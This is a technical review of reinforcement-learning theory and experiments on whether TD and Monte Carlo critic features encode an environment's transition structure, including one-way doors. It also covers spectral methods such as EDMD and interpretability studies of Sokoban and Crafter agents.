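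Le Lan and colleagues also prove that, averaged over random rewards, every rotated version of the features on the cycle is equally good for predicting values by TD. At γ = 0.9, if a reward of 1 is placed in each state in turn, the squared errors sum to 1/(1 + γ/2)² = 0.48 at every angle. A least-squares fit with the same features would leave an error of 0.37.

For one particular reward, the angle does matter. If the reward is in a single state, the squared error varies between 0 and 0.32 as the features rotate, because they can express the value function exactly only at some angles. Le Lan and colleagues' result is therefore of little help to an agent with only one reward and too few features.

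### Tests on small chains

To check the theory, Le Lan and colleagues generated 30 random transition matrices with 50 states and trained three features on each for 100,000 steps. They used one task per state, equal state weights and the exact transition probabilities, and they solved for the best weights at every step. They measured how far the features were from a target subspace with the distance

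1 − tr(Π*Π)/k,

where Π and Π* are the matrices that project onto the features' span and the target. The distance is 0 if the two spans are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. With three features, two spans that share only the constant function and are otherwise perpendicular are at distance 2/3, so a moderate distance can hide complete disagreement about everything an interpreter cares about.

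Monte Carlo features approached the left singular vectors of M, and TD features approached the top invariant subspace of P. On symmetric matrices, both rules reached the same subspace. These results are good evidence for the theory under its own assumptions. But to avoid convergence problems, Le Lan and colleagues generated only matrices with real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. These matrices can be directed, but none of them represents a chain in which TD features would have to rotate.

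In a separate experiment, Le Lan and colleagues trained a single feature in a four-state room and made the policy gradually greedier, which increased the angle between the top left and top right singular vectors of M. They then compared the invariant subspace with the singular vector as features for a critic trained by TD. The invariant subspace gave the lower error as the angle grew, although neither was the best possible feature.

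The ledge example from the third view shows why. Let u and v be the top left and right singular vectors of M, both of unit length, and σ their singular value. The best prediction from the feature u is σu(v·r), but TD learning gives σu(u·r)/(u·v). TD projects the reward onto u instead of v, then divides by u·v, which inflates the result more as the angle between u and v grows. On the ledge, γ is 0.9 and u·v is 0.82. If the only reward is on the ledge, the true values of the ledge and the ground are 1.82 and 0, but TD with this feature predicts 6.5 and 7.8. With the constant function, which spans the top one-dimensional invariant subspace, TD predicts 5 in both states.

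| Single feature | Squared error, weights fitted to true values | Squared error, weights learned by TD |
|---|---|---|
| Constant function (top invariant subspace) | 3.3 | 70 |
| Top left singular vector of M | 2.0 | 83 |

Each error is the sum of the errors in two cases, one with a reward of 1 in the first state and one with a reward of 1 in the second, with both states weighted equally. In this example, each training rule leads to the feature that suits it better, but TD predicts poorly with either feature because a single feature is far too few.

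### Value error when the chain is directed

A critic's predictions might improve steadily even if its features never settle. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, study a critic that updates its features and weights together. They measure its error as

E = ½ (Φw − V)^T D(I − γP) (Φw − V),

summed over tasks if there are several. If the chain is reversible, E never increases, and it falls at every moment until learning stops. The reason is that TD moves the predictions according to D(I − γP), while the gradient of E involves only the symmetric part of that matrix. Reversibility makes DP symmetric, so the two agree and TD becomes plain gradient descent on E. In a directed chain, the antisymmetric part adds a sideways push, as it did on the cycle, and the proof no longer applies.

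To see what happens then, Tang and Munos simulated 100 random chains with 30 states. Each transition matrix was 95% a random permutation, which sends every state to one fixed successor, and 5% random noise. The median error fell over time, though not at every step. It fell fastest when the weights were always optimal for the current features and slowest when the weights and features learned at the same rate.

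These chains are strongly directed, since a random permutation of 30 states splits into about four one-way loops on average. But permutation matrices are normal, so the simulations are much weaker evidence about non-normal chains such as the corridor. By contrast, the matrices of Le Lan and colleagues could have non-orthogonal eigenvectors but no complex ones.

Real critics are nonlinear, and training at one state changes the predictions at others. Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove that if D(I − γP) has a complex eigenvalue, which requires non-reversible transitions, there is a function approximator for which TD diverges from any starting point. They build it by restricting the predictions to a spiral around the true values, so that the rotation in the updates pushes the predictions outwards. They call the construction somewhat pathological.

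For a broad class of networks, including those with ReLU activations, they prove that the size of the predictions keeps returning to near or below ‖r‖/(1 − γ) for any chain, where ‖r‖ is the size of the reward under the stationary distribution. The theorem rules out unlimited growth of the predictions, but it does not show which features the network learns, since a critic that predicted zero everywhere would also satisfy the bound.

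### What longer returns change

Many agents use n-step targets, a compromise between TD and Monte Carlo that adds n observed rewards to the critic's prediction for the state n steps ahead. Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that this replaces D(I − γP) with D(I − (γP)^n) in the learning dynamics. As n grows, (γP)^n shrinks towards zero and the matrix approaches D, which is symmetric for every chain. Longer returns thus make learning behave as if the environment were more reversible.

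Their reversibility coefficient measures the effect. For n-step returns on a large one-way ring, it is 2/γ^(2n) − 1. At γ = 0.99, that gives 1.04 for one step, 1.4 for ten and 13.9 for a hundred. Their convergence theorem allows a network to generalise more between states when the coefficient is higher. In their spiral example, which lies outside the theorem's assumptions, three-step returns were enough to stop the divergence, and so was adding enough reverse transitions to the chain.

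Longer returns also change the subspace. According to Le Lan and colleagues, the features of an n-step critic can stop only at invariant subspaces of a modified matrix. With one task per state and equal weights, this matrix simplifies to

MM^T (I − γ^n P^n)^T.

For n = 1, the matrix equals M, which gives the invariant subspaces of P. As n grows, it approaches MM^T, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of M. Increasing n therefore moves the critic from the second view's features to the third view's.

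The three-state corridor shows how quickly this can happen. With γ = 0.9 and a single feature, the leading eigenvector of this matrix is:

| Length of return | Feature on states 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 steps | 1, 0.78, 0.30 |
| 3 steps or more | 1, 0.85, 0.49 |

With one-step returns, the feature is useless in two of the three states. Two-step returns move it most of the way to the singular vector, and three-step returns move it all the way, because every episode is over by then. The change is slower in long episodes with γ near 1, where γ^n P^n is still large after a few steps. On the ring, the return length n does not change which subspaces are invariant, because P is normal. To choose what to compare with a critic's features, an interpreter therefore needs to know the return length used in the training code and how that code treats episode ends.

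### One reward fixes one direction

All these subspaces assume many prediction tasks, but an ordinary critic predicts the value of one reward. The matrix G then has a single column, r. With equal state weights, the matrix that decides where TD features can stop is

M r r^T = V r^T.

The matrix Vrᵀ turns any function f into V multiplied by the number r·f. It has rank one, and if r·V is not zero, V is its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. A subspace is invariant under this matrix only if it contains V or all its functions are perpendicular to r. If it contains V, the critic predicts V exactly, so the TD error is zero and learning stops. If all its functions are perpendicular to r, the weights are zero and the critic predicts zero everywhere, but a random start would almost certainly avoid this case.

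The other k − 1 dimensions can be anything. Monte Carlo and residual-gradient training have the same solutions here, because both losses are zero whenever the features can express V. The second and third views therefore agree for a single reward and tabular features, and neither predicts a map.

The updates show the same limit. In the equations of Tang and Munos, the features change at the rate

D(r − (I − γP)Φw) w^T,

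up to the learning rate. The first factor is a single function on the states, the expected TD error multiplied by how often the agent visits each state. Every feature changes by a multiple of that function, so at any moment all the features are learning the same thing. The pattern changes over time, but only until V fits.

V can still reflect some of the layout. In the two-room example, the reward in state 6 makes V much higher in the right room than in the left. But with the opposite rewards in states 1 and 2, a critic could predict V perfectly without any sign of the door. Tang and Munos make the general point with an example from Bellemare and colleagues. A critic with a single feature equal to V and a weight of 1 makes no errors, but the feature is specific to its reward and does not capture general information about P.

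With T tasks, MG and MGG^T have rank at most T, so determining k features takes at least k tasks. Ordinary training provides some variety in the functions a critic must fit. A critic that outputs a separate value for each action fits one function per action. An agent that improves its policy also has to fit a new value function each time the policy changes, which could leave traces of several value functions in the features. But the theory assumes a fixed policy and leaves open whether the features keep directions that the critic no longer needs.

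Researchers can also add artificial tasks with random rewards. Tang and Munos prove that if P is symmetric and the rewards satisfy GG^T = I, TD with optimal weights never decreases tr(Φ^T MΦ), a measure of how much of M's spectrum the features capture. Random rewards approximately satisfy the condition on G, and the approximation improves as their number grows. Tang and Munos compared 1, 2, 4 and 8 random rewards on 100 directed chains with 30 states and two features. More rewards raised the measure faster and to a higher level, and between four and eight were enough to come close to the maximum.

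However, this measure depends only on the symmetric part of M, because tr(Φ^T MΦ) equals tr(Φ^T M^T Φ). High scores in a directed chain therefore show that the features capture the symmetrised dynamics, but the features may not span an invariant subspace of P.

Le Lan and colleagues measured how the kind of random task affects the subspace a critic learns, using a four-room grid and five features. With enough tasks, mutually perpendicular tasks brought the features closest to the target subspace for both Monte Carlo and TD. Tasks with independent normally distributed rewards gave the largest error for TD at every number of tasks, but scaling each task to the same length reduced it.

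### Evidence from deep networks

The experiments with neural networks mostly measure how well agents perform, not which subspace their features span. Tang and Munos added 16 random rewards as extra tasks to DQN, a standard deep agent, and trained it on 15 Atari games with three random seeds. Scores improved only marginally over a DQN with a tuned learning rate. They also made the final layers learn faster than the rest of the network, which brings training closer to the theory's assumption of optimal weights, but this usually made performance worse. They suggest that the faster final layers left the rest of the network with less to learn from.

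Le Lan and colleagues pretrained networks with two hidden layers on extra tasks before giving them a real reward, in a four-room grid and in Mountain Car. Pretraining sped up later learning in both. The two best sets of tasks depended on the environment's dynamics. One used the right singular vectors of M as rewards, and the other grouped states using a learned model of which states follow which. This supports the idea that tasks should reflect the dynamics, but the policy during pretraining was uniformly random, and the four-room moves were reversible. Neither experiment tests whether a deep critic reaches the predicted subspace in an environment with one-way passages.

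This comparison does not cover other 2025 and 2026 studies of deep critics in directed environments, which may have tested the predictions more directly. A direct test would train deep critics by Monte Carlo, one-step TD and n-step TD in an environment with known one-way doors, then measure the distance from their hidden layers to each candidate subspace. It would also need to vary the number of prediction tasks, because with a single reward the theory predicts only that the features can express V.

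## Whether the environment's layout can be recovered from critic features

An interpreter who had the whole successor representation could recover the environment exactly, one-way doors included. M is the inverse of I − γP, and solving for P gives

P = (I − M^(-1))/γ.

For the ledge and the ground at γ = 0.9, the rows of M are (1.82, 8.18) and (0, 10). Its inverse has rows (0.55, −0.45) and (0, 0.1), and P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ gives the true transitions. The formula works for every P, including those with complex or missing eigenvectors, so directed transitions alone do not prevent recovery of the layout. The layout is hard to recover from a critic because a critic has few features and usually only one reward.

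### From M to a critic

Small relative errors in M can produce large errors in P, even when the estimate of M is nearly complete. If the estimate is off by a small matrix E, the resulting P is off by about (I − γP)E(I − γP)/γ. With states weighted by the stationary distribution, this error is at most about four times the size of E when γ is near 1. But M is much larger than P. At γ = 0.99, M multiplies constant functions by 100, while P leaves them unchanged. A 1% error in M can therefore produce an error in P up to about four times the size of P.

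How much an error in M distorts the recovered P depends on the error's pattern. On an unbiased ring of 12 states at γ = 0.9, an error that is the same for every pair of states shrinks 90-fold when P is computed from M, while an error that flips sign from each state to the next grows fourfold. The fine patterns that record which states are neighbours are therefore the hardest to recover. Errors in M also make it hard to prove that a move is impossible. If the interpreter reads the zero in the ledge example's M as 0.1, the formula gives the agent on the ground a 0.6% chance per step of climbing back.

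If only k features survive, the corresponding version of M has rank k and no inverse, but the interpreter can still rebuild the part of P that those features carry. In the two-room example with one door, the two leading eigenvectors approximately recover movement between rooms but not the steps within them. They give an agent in state 1 a 95% chance of being in the left room one step later, close to the true 100%. But they split this into 30% for staying in state 1, 30% for state 2 and 35% for state 3, when the agent actually never stays in state 1 and is equally likely to move to state 2 or 3.

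Having few rewards is a separate limit on recovering the transitions. For a known reward r with value function V, the Bellman equation gives PV = (V − r)/γ, the expected value of the next state. That is one number per state, but a state with many possible successors has many unknown transition probabilities. Each further reward adds one more number per state.

### Features without fixed axes

If an invertible matrix C mixes a critic's features, the output weights can be adjusted to give the same values, so a pattern in a single neuron may mean nothing by itself. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat their summary of transitions as defined only up to a change of coordinates. Any quantity used to interpret the features should therefore not depend on C.

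One such quantity comes from predicting the next features from the current ones:

1. Run the trained agent with frozen weights and store the last hidden layer's activations φ(s) and φ(s') for each pair of consecutive states. Treat the ends of episodes as the training code does.
2. Drop the directions in which the activations hardly vary, and add a constant feature if the rest do not already span one.
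3. Find the k × k matrix K for which φ(s)K is the best least-squares prediction of φ(s').
4. Compute the eigenvalues λ of K and their eigenvectors c. Each c gives a function φ(s)c on the states.

Replacing the features φ with φC turns K into C^(-1)KC, which has the same eigenvalues, and leaves the functions φ(s)c unchanged. The eigenvalues of the matrix A that Ghosh and Bellemare use to test stability can change under this replacement, so they cannot substitute for K's.

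In dynamical systems research, the procedure is called extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD). It estimates the Koopman operator, which maps a function of the state to that function's value one step later. In a random environment, P maps the function to its expected value one step later.

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control* (Redman, 2026) applies a similar method to trained agents in three standard control tasks, but fits linear models to the agents' sequences of states and actions rather than to a critic's activations. On CartPole, the reward of agents trained with the A2C algorithm barely rose over the first 1,000 epochs, but the largest eigenvalue of the fitted model was already shrinking, and the reward rose sharply by epoch 1,600. Fitted eigenvalues can therefore carry information about behaviour that the reward does not. However, they do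 not give the environment's layout, and Redman restricts the method to fully observed, deterministic environments.

His models also have a separate term for the agent's action. K has no such term, so it mixes what the environment allows with what the policy does. An interpreter who wants to know what the environment allows could fit one matrix per action, if the data contain enough examples of each.

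### When the eigenvalues of K are genuine

If the features are closed under P, K is the matrix B from the second view, and all its eigenvalues are eigenvalues of P, however the data weight the states. If the features are not closed but their span contains an eigenvector of P, its eigenvalue still appears exactly in K. K's other eigenvalues come from applying P and then projecting back onto the features, so they may not be eigenvalues of P. Chen, Mezić and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Invariant Dictionary*, call these false values spectral pollution and point out that nothing in EDMD's output distinguishes them from genuine ones. EDMD can also miss genuine eigenvalues, an error that *On residual bounds of the EDMD solution to the eigenvalue problem* (2026) calls spectral invisibility.

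The three-state cycle shows how much this matters for recovering direction. Suppose the critic's two features are the constant function and any nonzero pattern that sums to zero. K then has eigenvalues 1 and −0.5, while the true eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.866i. The fit keeps the real part but loses the rotation, giving the same −0.5 as an unbiased walk on an undirected triangle.

For a reversible chain sampled from its stationary distribution, the eigenvalues of K are real and its second-largest never exceeds that of P, so K can make a bottleneck look wider than it is but never narrower. This bound can fail for directed chains. In the 20-state corridor whose last state ends the episode, a single constant feature gives K = 0.95, although the only eigenvalue of P is 0. The 0.95 is still useful as the chance that the episode continues from a randomly chosen state.

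The usual safeguard is to check each eigenvalue separately by measuring the residual, which for f = φ(s)c is the size of Pf − λf relative to f. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (2025) calls it a common mistake to interpret every computed pair without this check, and *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) discards all pairs whose residual is above a chosen threshold. On the cycle, the false eigenvalue −0.5 has a residual of 0.87 and fails the check.

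When transitions are random, the average of (f(s') − λf(s))² over recorded steps includes the variance of f(s') as well as the squared residual. For the second eigenvector of the two-room example, this average is 0.37 relative to the size of f², so the naive check would reject it even though it is an exact eigenvector. If the simulator can be reset to a chosen state, the interpreter can draw two independent next states from each s and multiply the two errors, which removes the variance on average.

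A small residual also does not prove that an eigenvalue exists. In the corridor, let f start at 1 and halve from each state to the next. Then Pf = f/2 everywhere except in the last state, and the residual for λ = 0.5 is below one millionth, yet 0.5 is only in the pseudospectrum of P and is not an eigenvalue. The interpreter can report that this pattern halves with every step the agent takes, but not that 0.5 is an eigenvalue.

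Chen and colleagues propose filtering before computing eigenvalues instead of after. They keep only functions that lie both in the span of the features and in its image one step later, and can repeat this until the remaining functions are closed under the transition. On the cycle, one round leaves only the constant function, which is the correct result for that critic. In their tests on three deterministic systems, intermediate levels of filtering removed false eigenvalues and kept the true ones that the features could represent.

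One of those systems was the Van der Pol oscillator, which has an unstable resting point surrounded by a cycle. With the same set of functions, one projection gave the eigenvalues of the resting point and another approximated those of the cycle. When features are not closed, the eigenvalues depend on how the data weight the states, and a critic's data come from the states its policy visited.

### One reward behind a one-way door

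The discussion so far assumes that the features distinguish the states. In a directed environment, a critic with one reward can predict perfectly without distinguishing many of them, because all states from which the agent can never reach the reward have value zero.

An example environment has two rooms of four cells each. The left room has cells 1 and 2 in its top row and cells 3 and 4 in its bottom row. The right room has cells 5 and 6 in its top row and cells 7 and 8 in its bottom row. A door connects cells 2 and 5. The agent moves at random to any neighbouring cell it can reach, and γ is 0.9. One cell gives a reward of 1 on every visit.

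| Reward | Door | Values in cells 1 to 4 | Values in cells 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 | two-way | 1.66, 1.19, 2.49, 1.66 | 0.65, 0.49, 0.49, 0.44 |
| Cell 3 | only from 2 to 5 | 1.38, 0.83, 2.25, 1.38 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cell 8 | only from 2 to 5 | 0.89, 1.17, 0.80, 0.89 | 2.13, 2.37, 2.37, 3.13 |

With a two-way door, the values in the right room fall with distance from the reward. Cells 6 and 7 have equal values only because they are mirror images, and the same is true of cells 1 and 4. With a one-way door and the reward in cell 3, every value in the right room is zero. The critic's values would be the same if the right room had 4,000 cells, or if the door were a pit that ended the episode. Moving the reward to cell 8 makes every cell's value positive again without changing the layout.

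Suppose the critic's features separate two cells exactly when their values differ. In the second row of the table, the groups are {1, 4}, {2}, {3} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. These features are closed under P, and K is the transition matrix between the groups. An interpreter can see from K that the agent moves from cell 2 to the last group with probability 1/3 and never returns. The eigenvalues of K are 1, 0.913, −0.913 and 0, all of which are also eigenvalues of P. K lacks P's eigenvalue −1, which comes from the agent alternating between the two colours of a chessboard pattern in the right room. The interpreter can therefore detect the one-way door but can't recover the layout of the room behind it.

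The critic's features could also span only V and the constant function. In that case, the second eigenvalue of K (with all cells weighted equally) is 0.79, which is not an eigenvalue of P.

Training need not make the critic merge the features of the cells in the right room. In the tabular equations, each update moves a state's features only along the current output weights, so most of the random differences from initialisation remain, but those differences are unrelated to which cells are neighbours.

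*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* suggests the same for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It proves that the hidden features align with the informative part of the TD target, by an amount that grows with the squared size of that part. The proof requires this part to exceed a positive threshold, but in the right room the correct target is zero everywhere. The paper also proves that a network can learn useful features at a stage of an episode with no reward from an imperfect value estimate at a later stage. This helps cells that lead to the reward, but the cells behind the door lead only to one another, so no such signal reaches them. The proofs concern smooth random environments constructed for the purpose, so they are only suggestive for a grid.

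A second reward in the right room would restore the missing cells. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) makes the general point that a collection of value functions contains more information about the environment than a single one. Saved checkpoints might also help, because they could show the order in which errors in the right room decay, which the finished critic does not retain. That order depends on the room's layout, since errors in a tabular critic's initial estimate decay at a rate of 1 − γλ along each eigenvector of P, even where the final value is zero.

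### A test with controls

All of this concerns simplified critics. To find out what a deep critic contains, an interpreter can train one in an environment whose P is known and compare:

1. Choose an environment with one-way doors and few enough states to list. Compute P for the final policy, with the same treatment of resets and termination as in the training code.
2. Compute the candidate subspaces: the leading eigenvectors of the symmetrised operator, the leading invariant subspace of P ranked by real part, and the leading left singular vectors of M. Add V as a fourth candidate.
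3. Collect the critic's activations in every state and keep the k directions that account for most of their variation. Choose k so that it does not split a complex pair.
4. Remove the constant function wherever it is common to both sides, and measure the distance to each candidate with the formula that Le Lan and colleagues used for small chains.
5. Repeat everything for several random seeds and for the controls below.

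The test can tell the candidates apart only in an environment where they differ. On a ring they coincide. In the three-state corridor with one feature, the invariant subspace is 0.67 from the symmetrised feature learned within episodes and 0.49 from the singular vector, but the symmetrised feature and the singular vector are only 0.07 apart, so the test could not separate those two with a noisy critic.

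Controls are essential because a layout can be recovered even from an untrained network's activations. If every state produces a different activation vector, an interpreter can label each vector, count the transitions between labels and obtain P exactly. The more informative test is whether training has arranged the features so that a few linear directions reflect the layout.

Images of neighbouring positions often look alike, so even random layers may produce features that vary smoothly over the environment. One control is therefore an untrained network with the same architecture. Another is the trained network with its weights shuffled within each layer, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys what the network learned. A third control shuffles the state labels to show how small a distance can arise by chance. For unrelated subspaces, the average distance is 1 − k/n with k features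 and n states, or 0.95 for 5 features and 104 states.

| Result for the trained critic | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| No closer to any candidate than the controls | Any map in the features comes from the input or the architecture |
| Close to the symmetrised eigenvectors only | Regions and bottlenecks are readable, the direction of doors is not |
| Close to the leading invariant subspace only | K is nearly exact and shows one-way passages |
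| Close to the singular vectors only | Features group states by shared futures, and direction needs further evidence |
| Far from all three, with V in the span | The critic has fitted its reward and holds no general map |
| Far from all three, with small residuals for K | The features are closed but are not the leading ones, so K is reliable for a part of the dynamics |

Parts of this test have been done before. *A Novel Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Learning Principal Subspaces* (2022) trained a network in Puddle World, where puddles slow the agent and make M asymmetric, and scored the learned subspace against an exact 10,000 by 10,000 matrix. But the network was trained to learn that subspace directly, whereas a critic is trained to predict reward.

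### What studies of trained agents have recovered

Most interpretability work on game-playing agents uses other methods, and the best-studied case, Sokoban, has irreversible moves. The agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box in the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent convolutional agent on 8-by-8 boards. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at each square how the agent would next step onto that square and how it would next push a box off it.

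These probes did far better than probes on the raw board, which suggests they weren't simply working out the plan from the input. Widening their input from one square to a patch of nine hardly improved them, so the information about each square sits at the matching location in the network. Changing the decoded plan also changed what the agent did. In one example, the agent considered a short route for a box, abandoned it as impossible and formed a longer one. The probes recover the agent's intended route rather than the walls, which are already visible in the input.

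Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent of the same type and read its plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations the size of the board. In the 59 they identified as path channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the memory in those 59 lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

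The weights between path channels encode how each move changes position. They extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along the path and erase it. The weights thus contain part of a directed transition model, much like the corridor's P, which shifts a function by one state. Taufeeque and colleagues read this part from the weights without using eigenvalues.

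The Sokoban result also limits the argument that feature axes are arbitrary. Single channels had meanings, and similar channels appeared in four other training runs. Convolution applies the same weights at every square, and nonlinear units act on each channel separately, so the network cannot mix its channels as freely as a linear theory allows. An interpreter should look at individual channels before assuming that they are arbitrary mixtures. The result is less helpful for understanding critics, because one hidden state feeds both the choice of action and the value prediction, and the plan it encodes may be there to support the choice of action.

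Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, directly examined the critic of an agent that played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft with a new map in every episode. They edited one aspect of a state and checked whether the predicted value changed as the rules of the game imply. A diamond should raise the value most if the agent also has an iron pickaxe, which it needs to collect the diamond. The critic ranked that combination above the three alternatives in 95.6% of cases, against 25% for a random ranking. The corresponding figure for iron was 87.7%.

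They conclude that the value function contains a model of the world. There is strong evidence that its values are consistent with these rules, but any accurate value function would pass the same tests, whether or not the hidden layer represents transitions. The rules also describe what the agent needs for each achievement, not where things are.

The same critic shows a hint of merging. Each achievement gives reward only once, and the predicted value fell to nearly zero once the agent had collected most of them, then stayed flat for most of the episode. At that point, predicting value requires little distinction between places. In 69% of episodes the agent killed itself by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas starving slowly lost reward. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this.

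*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to reconstruct grid worlds from a language model's activations, and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and goal. Linear probes reached only 39.1% accuracy in a setting where small neural networks did better, which suggests that the model encodes the layout nonlinearly. Comparing linear subspaces or fitting K to raw activations would miss much of a map encoded this way.

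*From Memories to Maps* (2025) compared the hidden states of transformers trained on reinforcement learning tasks with a matrix whose entries are γ^D, where D is the number of actions from one state to another. That matrix is close in form to M for an agent that always takes the shortest route, so this comparison is the nearest to those above. But it scores the overall similarity of two matrices and does not compare their eigenvectors. The matrix built from the hidden states is symmetric by construction, so it could not match one-way distances. The researchers also chose the γ that gave the highest similarity, so the scores look somewhat better than they would with a value fixed in advance.

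Researchers who have obtained spectral features from deep networks, such as Machado and colleagues, trained the networks to produce them. In the Atari agent of Lintunen and Machado, the smoothest features came to mark weakly connected regions, but the network that predicts reward has its own encoder. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* builds its features from recorded transitions and requires knowing which cell the agent occupies at every step. None of these results shows what a critic trained only on reward would contain.
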